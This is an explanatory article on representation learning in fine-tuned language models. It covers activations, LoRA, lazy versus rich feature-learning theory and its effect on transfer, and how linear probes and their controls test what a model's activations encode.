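# What representation learning can tell us about what fine-tuned models encode

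## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to encode something?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained neural network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Developers use it to turn a general language model, which predicts how a text continues, into an assistant, or to teach it new facts. Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a network learns to turn raw input into internal patterns from which it can compute an answer. These patterns may show why a model fine-tuned on a document can often repeat the document but still fail to answer a plain question about it.

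Researchers often write that a model "encodes" a fact or a property. They use the word for claims of very different strength, and telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer might be given the unfinished sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born in". Anya is one of 100,000 invented people for whom Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote synthetic biographies in *Physics of Language Models* to study how models store facts. The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "born" is probably one token, while an unusual name may take several. It then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has 768 numbers in the smaller models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained, and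 4,096 in the Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the first case and 32 in the second. Every layer does two things. Its attention component carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the vector over "born" can take in something about who was born. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their result to the vector already there. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, the update at layer ℓ is, apart from a rescaling step,

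h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention has made its addition. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. If the sentence about Anya comes to eight tokens, a 12-layer model computes 96 activations for it, or 73,728 numbers, and anyone who holds the model's weights can record or overwrite every one of them. A representation is the pattern in these activations, at a stated layer and position, by which the network distinguishes one input from another.

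The model computes its prediction from a single activation, the one at the last layer over the last token. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Any information that affects the prediction must therefore reach that vector, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out. To continue with "Princeton", the model must move information about Anya from the positions of her name to the position of "in".

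The activation at each word also depends only on that word and the words before it. In a biography, the name comes first, but in the question "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" it comes after the words that specify what is being asked. The activations over "Forger" can therefore be quite different in the two places. A claim about what a model represents means little unless it specifies a layer and a position.

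### What fine-tuning changes

The matrices in these computations consist of weights, and pretraining sets their values. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model its language ability and general knowledge. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. The base model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned.

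Developers have to choose which weights may move. Full fine-tuning lets them all move, so adapting a model with 175 billion weights produces another 175 billion to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, whose name stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, which must be the product of two thin matrices:

W becomes W + BA.

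If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the incoming activation to r numbers and B expands these to d numbers, so the added product BA can shift W's output along at most r directions, whatever the training data. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when fine-tuning begins.

GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted, has square attention matrices with d = k = 12,288. Full fine-tuning trains about 151 million weights in each matrix, while LoRA with r = 4 trains 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, fewer by a factor of 1,536. After training, the developer can add BA to W and run the model at its usual speed. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in different ways, even where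 the resulting models do equally well on the task. Someone studying what training leaves behind therefore can't treat the methods as interchangeable.

Fine-tuning methods differ in what they reward, as well as in which weights they change. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good responses and raises the probability of each token in them, much as pretraining does. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and its scores are used to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can also use other rewards, such as whether the answer to a mathematics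 problem is correct. The model writes several answers, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as typical stages of current fine-tuning, with DPO usually coming after the supervised stage. The difference in training signal matters for questions about format, because a supervised example specifies the exact wording of the wanted answer, while a reward only scores the answer as a whole.

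### Three claims in one word

To say that a fine-tuned model encodes Anya's birth city means, at minimum, that an observer can decode the city from the model's activations. To test this, a researcher would record the activations over many people's names and train a simple classifier on them, usually a linear probe, to predict where each person was born.

The restriction to a simple decoder matters because decodability always depends on the method, and a very powerful decoder may be doing the processing that the claim credits to the model. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, begins with a notion of representation that requires only statistical dependence. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every layer of a network represents the network's input. The signal leaving the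 retina also contains the identity of the object in view, but it needs a great deal of further processing before a simple decoder could extract that identity.

A stronger claim is that the model's answers depend on the representation. Information can be decodable without affecting behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze, whose internal state might carry easily decodable detail about the texture of the walls that has no bearing on its search for food. Testing the stronger claim requires changing the representation and seeing whether the answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a simple case from grammar. After the word "People", a language model should favour "are" over "is", but if a researcher edits the activation from plural to singular, the model should favour "is". For Anya, one could overwrite the activation over her name with that of somebody born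 in Chicago and see whether the model's answer changes to Chicago.

The third claim is that the model uses the same representation of the city whether it is continuing a biography or answering a quiz. Herrmann and Levinstein require something similar before they call a representation belief-like. Rewording a sentence should leave the decoded belief unchanged, and a single decoding scheme should work across subjects. Existing decoders have done badly by this standard. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests, decoders for whether a statement is true scored above 80% on plain facts but between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. Negation changes what a sentence says, so this was a harder test than rewording. Still, the drop suggests that a decoder fitted to one kind of sentence may detect something that merely correlates with the property in those sentences.

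Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others. A probe may read the city from the activations at Anya's name while the model's answer depends on activations at another position. The representation may affect the answer in a biography but not in a multiple-choice question. "The same representation" is also ambiguous. A decoder trained on documents may work on questions even if the model's own readout (the later computation that turns the representation into an answer) uses the representation only in documents. It is safest to use "encode" only for the weakest claim, that a simple, stated method can read the property from the activations. Claims about use and sharing then need their own tests.

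### One biography in four formats

An input format is the form in which the same content reaches the model. In the biography that Allen-Zhu and Li give as their example, Anya was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A model might meet her birthplace in any of these ways:

| Input format | What the model receives | Correct output |
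|---|---|---|
| Document | Anya Briar Forger was born in | Princeton |
| Open question | What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger? | Princeton |
| Multiple-choice item | Where was Anya Briar Forger born? (A) Menlo Park (B) Princeton (C) Chicago | B |
| Reversed statement | The person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, is | Anya Briar Forger |

The fact is the same in every format, but the computation can hardly be the same. The open question puts the request before the name and ends on different words, so the activation that has to produce the answer comes from a different context. The multiple-choice item already contains the city, and the model has to match it to a letter. The reversed statement gives the city and the date, and the model has to supply the name, so a representation that forms over the name can't help because the name hasn't appeared yet. The statement includes both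 the city and the date because many of the 100,000 people share a birthplace and, with only 67,200 possible dates, some must also share a date.

Other changes can be mistaken for a change of format. If the model reads about Anya's birthplace and the test asks for her employer, the content has changed. If the test asks which of two people is older, the task has changed, because the model must compare two facts as well as recall them. If the test asks about somebody else, the entity has changed. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, make a related distinction between paraphrase, which words the same fact differently, and entailment, where a new fact follows necessarily from known ones. They distinguish both from statistical generalisation, where the model infers a new fact from a rule that usually but not always holds. In their experiments,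 a model learns that the emblem of Paris is a crab and must guess the emblem of Munich, which is much more than a change of format.

Two of the four formats in the table, the reversed statement and the multiple-choice item, are borderline cases. Mehri and Schütze count inverse relations as entailment, which would make the reversed statement an inference from the original fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a finding that gives this view some support, that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach "B is A". The same work distinguishes recall from recognition, and a multiple-choice item relies on recognition. A model that fails on either format may lack a skill that a reworded open question does not require.

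### Why test scores leave the matter open

The usual way to check a trained model is in-distribution testing, which uses new examples of the same kind as the training data. As *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out, a good score guarantees good performance only on more examples of that kind. Out-of-distribution testing uses examples that differ from the training data, and the term is uninformative unless the writer states how they differ. Allen-Zhu and Li use it for questions that keep the familiar form but are about people who never appeared in the question-and-answer training, so only the entity changes. Testing the same facts in a new format is also called out-of-distribution testing, but it is a different experiment.

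What we conclude about a fine-tuned model can depend on which test we use. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuned versions of OPT 30B, an open-weight language model, scored 86.0% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 49.7% on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with very similar wording mean the same thing. Two models with the same in-distribution score may also differ on other data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that 100 copies of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned for the same task, performed similarly on the ordinary test set but varied widely on examples from outside it.

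In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of invented countries. At first, one copy saw the capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both copies then had identical training on new capitals, all written as statements. They completed such statements correctly 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7%. But both scored 88.5% on "The capital city of X is".

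The difference between the two copies did not show in the trained format. Jang and colleagues also compared how much probability each copy gave the correct answer in that format, and found no detectable gap. This fits a general point made by Barez and colleagues that models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways.

The list entry shows that the first copy fails, but not why. The copy may have tied each capital so closely to the trained wording that its activations don't carry the capital at all when it processes the list entry. Alternatively, the activations may carry the capital in both formats, while the readout uses it in only one. Testing more formats would show more precisely when the copy fails, but it wouldn't separate these two possibilities. That requires recording the activations and then altering them.

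## What is feature learning?

Feature learning is training that changes what a network's activations distinguish. A network can also learn new answers without feature learning, if training changes only how the readout uses distinctions the activations already make.

Feature learning began as a way to save labour. Machine learning systems used to depend on features that engineers designed by hand, such as the number of exclamation marks in an email for a spam filter. In *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observed that this work took up much of the effort of applying machine learning, and argued that algorithms should find useful features themselves. A deep network that learned its own features had just cut the best error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, from 26.1% to 15.3%.

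Bengio and colleagues also expected learned features to help with new tasks. If features capture the separate factors that explain the data, many tasks can share them, and each task can use the relevant subset. Much of the theory of fine-tuning is about when learned features do help with new tasks.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Researchers who study the inside of language models often use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space. For example, if the activations for singular and plural nouns fall at different positions along some direction, that direction is the model's feature for grammatical number.

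In learning theory, the word usually refers to the feature map, which is the whole function that turns an input into the numbers on which a linear readout works:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Here x is the input, φ(x) is its list of features and w holds the readout weights. In a transformer, φ(x) could be the last layer's activation at the last token, and w could be the part of the output matrix that computes the score for "Princeton". Training can change only w, or both w and φ.

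Features can change under one of these meanings but not under another. Suppose that training rotates every activation and rotates w to match. The outputs stay the same, and so do the dot products φ(x) · φ(x′), which measure how similar two inputs are in the representation the readout uses. But the direction for grammatical number has moved, so a probe fitted before training may fail. A researcher using the old probe might conclude that the features had changed, while a theorist would see the same feature map in new coordinates.

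A function that measures the similarity of two inputs in this way is called a kernel. Classical kernel methods fix the kernel in advance. Bengio and colleagues point out that learning a representation and then applying a kernel method to it amounts to learning the kernel.

### The tangent kernel

When training changes all the weights, φ alone doesn't determine how the network learns. The gradient ∇f(x) does more. It lists, for each weight in the network, how fast the output for x changes as that weight changes. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients:

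K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A single training step shows what it measures. Suppose the output for x′ is too low by an amount e. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights by η · e · ∇f(x′), where η is a small step size. The output for another input x then changes by about

η · e · K(x, x′).

The kernel therefore measures how far training on one input moves the answer to another. Let x′ be the prompt "Anya Briar Forger was born in" and x the question about her birth city. If the kernel between them is close to zero, a training step on the statement hardly affects the answer to the question. (A language model has many outputs, so its kernel is a table of numbers for each pair of inputs, but the logic is the same.)

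If training changes only the readout, the gradient is just φ(x), and the tangent kernel reduces to φ(x) · φ(x′).

### Lazy and rich training

The tangent kernel depends on the weights, so training can change it. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays nearly fixed, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features were set before training. In the rich regime, the kernel changes substantially as the network adapts to the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that lazy training comes from how a model's output is scaled and isn't limited to very large networks, although earlier work had suggested it was.

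The smallest possible example has one input and two weights:

f(x) = v · w · x.

The first weight, w, produces the feature w · x, and the readout weight, v, multiplies it to give the output. The output's gradient has two entries, w · x for v and v · x for w, so the kernel at x = 1 is v² + w². Both weights start at the same value, and training keeps them equal. The task requires the output to rise by 1.

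If both weights start at 10, the output must go from 100 to 101. Each weight moves to about 10.05, and the kernel goes from 200 to 202. If both start at 0.1, the output must go from 0.01 to 1.01. Each weight moves to about 1.005, and the kernel goes from 0.02 to 2.02. Increasing the output by 1 therefore changes the kernel by 1% in the first network and multiplies it by 101 in the second.

Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion for the squared error. Training is lazy if the distance between the initial output and the target, times the curvature of the model, divided by the squared size of its gradient, is much smaller than 1. In the example, the result is 1/(2 × 10²) = 0.005 for the large weights and 1/(2 × 0.1²) = 50 for the small ones.

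With a single input, the kernel can only grow or shrink. Adding a second input with its own pair of weights shows how the change in the kernel affects later learning. Suppose the task uses only the first input. In the network that started at 0.1, the kernel's entry for that input is now 2.02, while the entry for the unused input is still 0.02. For the same error, the next training step will change the first coefficient about a hundred times as much as the second. In the network that started at 10, the entries are 202 and 200, so the first task will have little effect on how the network learns the next one.

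The regime also affects which solution a network finds when several solutions fit the data. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows this for diagonal linear networks, which extend the example to any number of inputs. Each input has its own path to the output, so the network computes f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient β is a product of two weights. (A second set of paths with a minus sign lets the coefficients start at zero and go negative.) When the starting weights are large, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the ℓ2 solution). As the starting weights approach zero, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 solution), which tends to be sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero.

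For a single training example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2, the ℓ2 solution is β = (0.8, 0.4) and the ℓ1 solution is β = (1, 0). Both fit the example perfectly, but for a new input (1, 0) they predict 0.8 and 1.

If only a few inputs matter, say r out of d, the sparse solution needs far less data than the ℓ2 solution. According to Woodworth and colleagues, it needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. They also found that the sparse limit is hard to reach, because the starting weights may have to be exponentially small.

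Neither regime is better for every network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues trained a wide ResNet, a common image-recognition network, to 91.0% test accuracy in the usual way and 56.7% in the lazy regime. For another network, VGG-11, the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. The lazy networks did worse partly because they failed to fit the training images, on which they reached only 55.0% and 61.0%. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider set of experiments, in which convolutional networks also did better with feature learning but fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime.

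### What pretraining makes cheap

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so both stages matter. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse the two together in diagonal linear networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They pretrain a network on one task until it makes no errors on the training data. Then they keep the first layer, reset every readout weight to a chosen value γ, adjust the paths so that the output is zero, and train on a second task.

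Many settings of the coefficients will usually fit the second task's data. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning picks the one with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient of size z in a given dimension costs

q_k(z) = (√k / 4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)].

The number k varies between dimensions and contains everything the network retains from pretraining. If k is large, the penalty on a coefficient z is about z²/(2√k). This is low for small coefficients, so the network tends to spread its solution over many dimensions where the penalty is low. If k is small, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to |z|, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

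The value of k comes from

√k = 2c(1 + λ) · [1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)] + γ²,

where β is the coefficient that the dimension acquired in pretraining and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number λ lies between −1 and 1 and compares the two layers at that moment; it is negative if the readout weights started out larger than the first-layer weights. When c is small, √k is about 2(1 + λ)|β| + γ² for a dimension that pretraining used and 4c(1 + λ) + γ² for one that it didn't. A used dimension thus gets a much larger k, which makes it cheap to reuse.

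In the simulations, pretraining typically uses a tenth of the dimensions, with coefficients of 3.16 or −3.16. With c = 0.001 and γ = 0, the formulas give these costs:

| Balance of layers | Dimension | Cost of coefficient 1 | Cost of coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (λ = 0) | Used in pretraining | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Equal (λ = 0) | Unused | 2.95 | 6.60 |
| Larger readout (λ = −0.99) | Used in pretraining | 1.59 | 3.86 |
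| Larger readout (λ = −0.99) | Unused | 5.26 | 11.21 |

When the two layers start at equal scale, the penalty for using an old dimension is about 1/38 of the penalty for using a new one. Doubling an old dimension's coefficient nearly quadruples its penalty, so there is little advantage in concentrating on a few old dimensions. With a larger initial readout, the penalty for an old dimension is 1/3.3 of that for a new one, but doubling the coefficient multiplies the penalty by only 2.4, which favors sparse solutions more. This difference arises because pretraining only has to get the product of the two weights right. When the readout starts larger, it holds more of that product, and the reset before fine-tuning discards that share.

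No choice of starting weights can avoid this trade-off. In the model, a 1% larger coefficient raises the penalty by between 1% (the most favourable to sparse solutions) and 2% (the least). A 1% larger coefficient from pretraining lowers the penalty by between 0% and 1%. Anguita and colleagues prove that the first percentage minus the second is never below 1. A network that reduces the penalty by the full 1% for features from pretraining therefore has no preference for sparse solutions, and one with the strongest preference for sparse solutions makes no use of the features from pretraining. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) had earlier found the same trade-off in the special case of vanishingly small starting weights.

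Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes by how strongly the network depends on pretraining and how strongly it prefers sparse solutions:

| Regime | Dependence on pretraining | Preference for sparse solutions | Task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | None | Strong | Needs only new dimensions |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | Strong | None | Needs exactly the old dimensions |
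| Lazy, pretraining-independent | None | None | None of those compared |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Partial | Partial | Needs a few of the old dimensions |

For the single example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2, the rich, pretraining-independent regime gives β = (1, 0) and the lazy, pretraining-independent regime gives (0.8, 0.4). If pretraining used only the second input, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime gives (0, 2). All three networks fit this fine-tuning example equally well, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 0.8 and 0.

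A very large c or γ makes β negligible in the formula, so every dimension has nearly the same k and fine-tuning is in the lazy, pretraining-independent regime. The first layer then still contains good features from pretraining, but they don't influence what fine-tuning learns. The regime in the last row, which Lippl and Lindsey call "nested feature selection", is perhaps the closest to what Bengio and colleagues hoped for from shared features, since fine-tuning selects the subset that the new task requires.

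The calculations of generalisation error rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, so Anguita and colleagues also trained diagonal networks with 5,000 inputs. The results followed the predictions. They found one exception to the rule that strong reuse is best when the tasks share all their dimensions. If there was too little pretraining data for the network to learn the pretraining task properly, a larger initial readout could help because it let fine-tuning correct the faulty features.

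### Tests on ResNets and transformers

Anguita and colleagues next tried the same adjustments on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart. Shrinking the initial weights of every stage except the last, which corresponds to a negative λ, improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Enlarging all the initial weights reduced it. Starting fine-tuning with a smaller readout helped at intermediate amounts of data. Smaller early layers still helped when they split the classes 60 to 40 and when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, and helped slightly less when they changed the optimiser. However, the ranking of the individual scale settings was not always consistent, and they did not control how many features the image tasks shared.

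The transformer had a single hidden layer and did modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Pretraining lasted a million steps and covered addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning lasted 32,000 steps and used one of nine moduli: the three from pretraining, three that share prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97) and three that don't (49, 127 and 169). Over 25 random starts per setting, smaller initial embedding weights generally gave lower error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, as expected if the network reuses features tied to the prime factors from pretraining.

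The activations of the ResNets changed roughly as the theory predicts for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. After fine-tuning, the last layer's activations spread over fewer dimensions, nearly all of which were already present after pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey had seen the same pattern in a ResNet-18 when they shrank all its weights between pretraining and fine-tuning, which also improved accuracy. In Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, the pattern seemed to be present without rescaling, and both shrinking and enlarging the weights reduced accuracy, so whether a given scale moves a model into or out of the useful regime evidently depends on its architecture.

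### When pretraining beats starting from scratch

A network that reuses its pretrained features may do worse on a new task than one trained from scratch. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) calculate when this happens in deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearities between them (*Features are fate*). The pretraining task and the new task each have a correct coefficient vector of length 1, and the angle θ between these vectors measures how much the tasks differ. Pretraining has unlimited data and takes place deep in the rich regime. The new task has n examples and d inputs.

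If n is smaller than d, full fine-tuning lowers the expected error, relative to training from scratch, by

(1 − n/d) · (2 cos θ − 1).

Pretraining therefore helps if θ is below 60° (cos θ > 1/2) and hurts if θ is larger. If n is greater than d, pretraining makes no difference, because the data then determine the solution.

We would get the same formula if the n examples corrected the coefficients in n directions and left the others unchanged. In the uncorrected directions, a network trained from scratch has coefficients of zero, and its average squared error is 1 − n/d. The fine-tuned network keeps its old coefficients there, and its error is (1 − n/d)(2 − 2 cos θ). If n = d/4 and there is no noise, training from scratch gives an error of 0.75, while fine-tuning gives 0.20 at an angle of 30° and 1.24 at 80°.

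Training only the readout carries a different risk. Rich pretraining on one task has collapsed the features to a single direction, so the readout can't learn any part of the new task that lies outside it. If the new task's direction is at an angle θ to that one, the error can't fall much below sin² θ (0.25 at 30°), however many examples the network sees.

This collapse is an extreme case. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study pretraining that amplifies the useful direction but keeps the others available. In their linear model with unlimited pretraining data, training a readout on these features is never worse than starting from scratch, and it is better whenever the tasks overlap at all. When the features collapse completely, they get the same sin² θ limit as Tahir and colleagues. They also find that scarce pretraining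 data can make feature learning harmful, because the network amplifies accidental patterns in its sample along with the real one.

Some of this holds in nonlinear networks. Tahir and colleagues trained the readouts of two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons and found a similar boundary between helpful and harmful pretraining. They could remove the harm by pretraining in a regime between lazy and rich. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained a two-layer network on 10,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, then trained it further on 200 images from two other classes. The pretrained network did better than one trained only on the 200 images, whether the second stage was lazy or rich.

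Tahir and colleagues also prove that common measures of the distance between two datasets need not predict whether transfer will succeed. Success depends on how well the network's learned features can express the new task.

### The distance to language models

In all of these theories, the two tasks require different outputs, and Tahir and colleagues draw the inputs for both from the same distribution. A change of format is nearly the reverse, since the right answer is still "Princeton" but the model has to produce it from different text. Lippl and Lindsey list the identical formats of their two tasks as a simplification, though they suggest extending their work to tasks with different training objectives. None of the formulas includes a measure of how differently a statement and a question activate the same network. The tangent kernel between the two prompts would be one, but these theories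 don't calculate it for transformers that read text.

The training procedure is different too. Anguita and colleagues reset the readout and start fine-tuning from an output of zero, whereas a language model normally keeps its output matrix and starts from its pretrained predictions. The theories mostly assume squared error and training that continues until the model fits the data exactly. They don't cover attention, token positions or LoRA. Several of the most important settings, such as the balance between layers, also have to be chosen before pretraining, so a developer who downloads a pretrained model can't choose them. Finding out which regime a language model's fine-tuning falls into requires measurement.

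Diagonal networks also lack something more basic, the ability to combine several inputs into a new feature. Their features are the inputs themselves, and training can only change how much each one counts. A language model must combine inputs to represent something like a person's birthplace. We then have to work out what a direction in its activation space encodes, whereas the third dimension of a diagonal network carries the third input by construction.

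## How do probes read what a representation contains?

To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a property, a layer and a token position, and records one labelled activation for each of many inputs. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the property has two values, such as true and false, the probe is usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, b is an offset, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Fitting adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probabilities, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The probe's output depends only on the component of x along w. For a property with many values, such as birth city, the probe has a separate w and b for each city, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

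The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used to fit it. Besides accuracy, a common measure is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Either measure will be too high if the researcher tries every layer and reports the one with the best test score. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) left one of their older analyses out of *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* for this reason.

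### What a high score can hide

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. If the activations identify each word, a flexible probe with enough data can memorise which label goes with which word, even if the representation doesn't group the words by label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

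| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost anything, so we learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

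The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block,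 the description length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the remaining labels and p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct one. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 1 bit if the probability is 0.5. The total is therefore small if the probe can learn the labels from a few examples.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Sending the tags uncompressed would take about 5,200 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had a shorter description, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

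Neither method rules out that a probe is detecting something correlated with the property of interest. A probe for harmful requests might detect alarming words, and random labels won't reveal this because the words are correlated with harmful requests. A researcher can check by training a second classifier on surface statistics of the text, such as word counts or length, and testing it and the probe on the same examples.

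*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes with text-only baselines on four open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The training prompts came from XSTest, where harmless requests ("How can I kill a Python process?") use the same alarming words as harmful ones. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt they hadn't seen. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier and 0.508 for prompt length alone. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. These results suggest that the probes detect more than the words, but part of what they detect is probably the appearance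 of harm.

Careful splits and controls can rule out particular shortcuts. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, pairs a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do better than chance by recognising position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

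When a probe predicts the birth cities of invented people, the obvious shortcut is to memorise which city goes with each name. If sentences about Anya appear in both the probe's training and test sets, it can learn that her name goes with Princeton, so the test should use only people who are absent from the probe's training set. A model that wasn't trained on the biographies is a useful baseline, since a probe on its activations should do no better on new people than always guessing the most common city.

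A multiple-choice item creates another difficulty because the city is already in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha have the same problem with prompts that assign tasks to entities. If a prompt lists eight of their 25 possible tasks, a probe that guesses among the listed tasks is right 12.5% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing among all 25. In another test, a text lists the contents of some boxes and then describes changes to them. The probes read the original contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29.

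### Refitting the probe after fine-tuning

A researcher can study fine-tuning by fitting one probe on the base model and a new one on each fine-tuned checkpoint. The new probes test whether the property can still be read from the model's representations. Early work on BERT, a family of language models that process a whole sentence at once, used this method.

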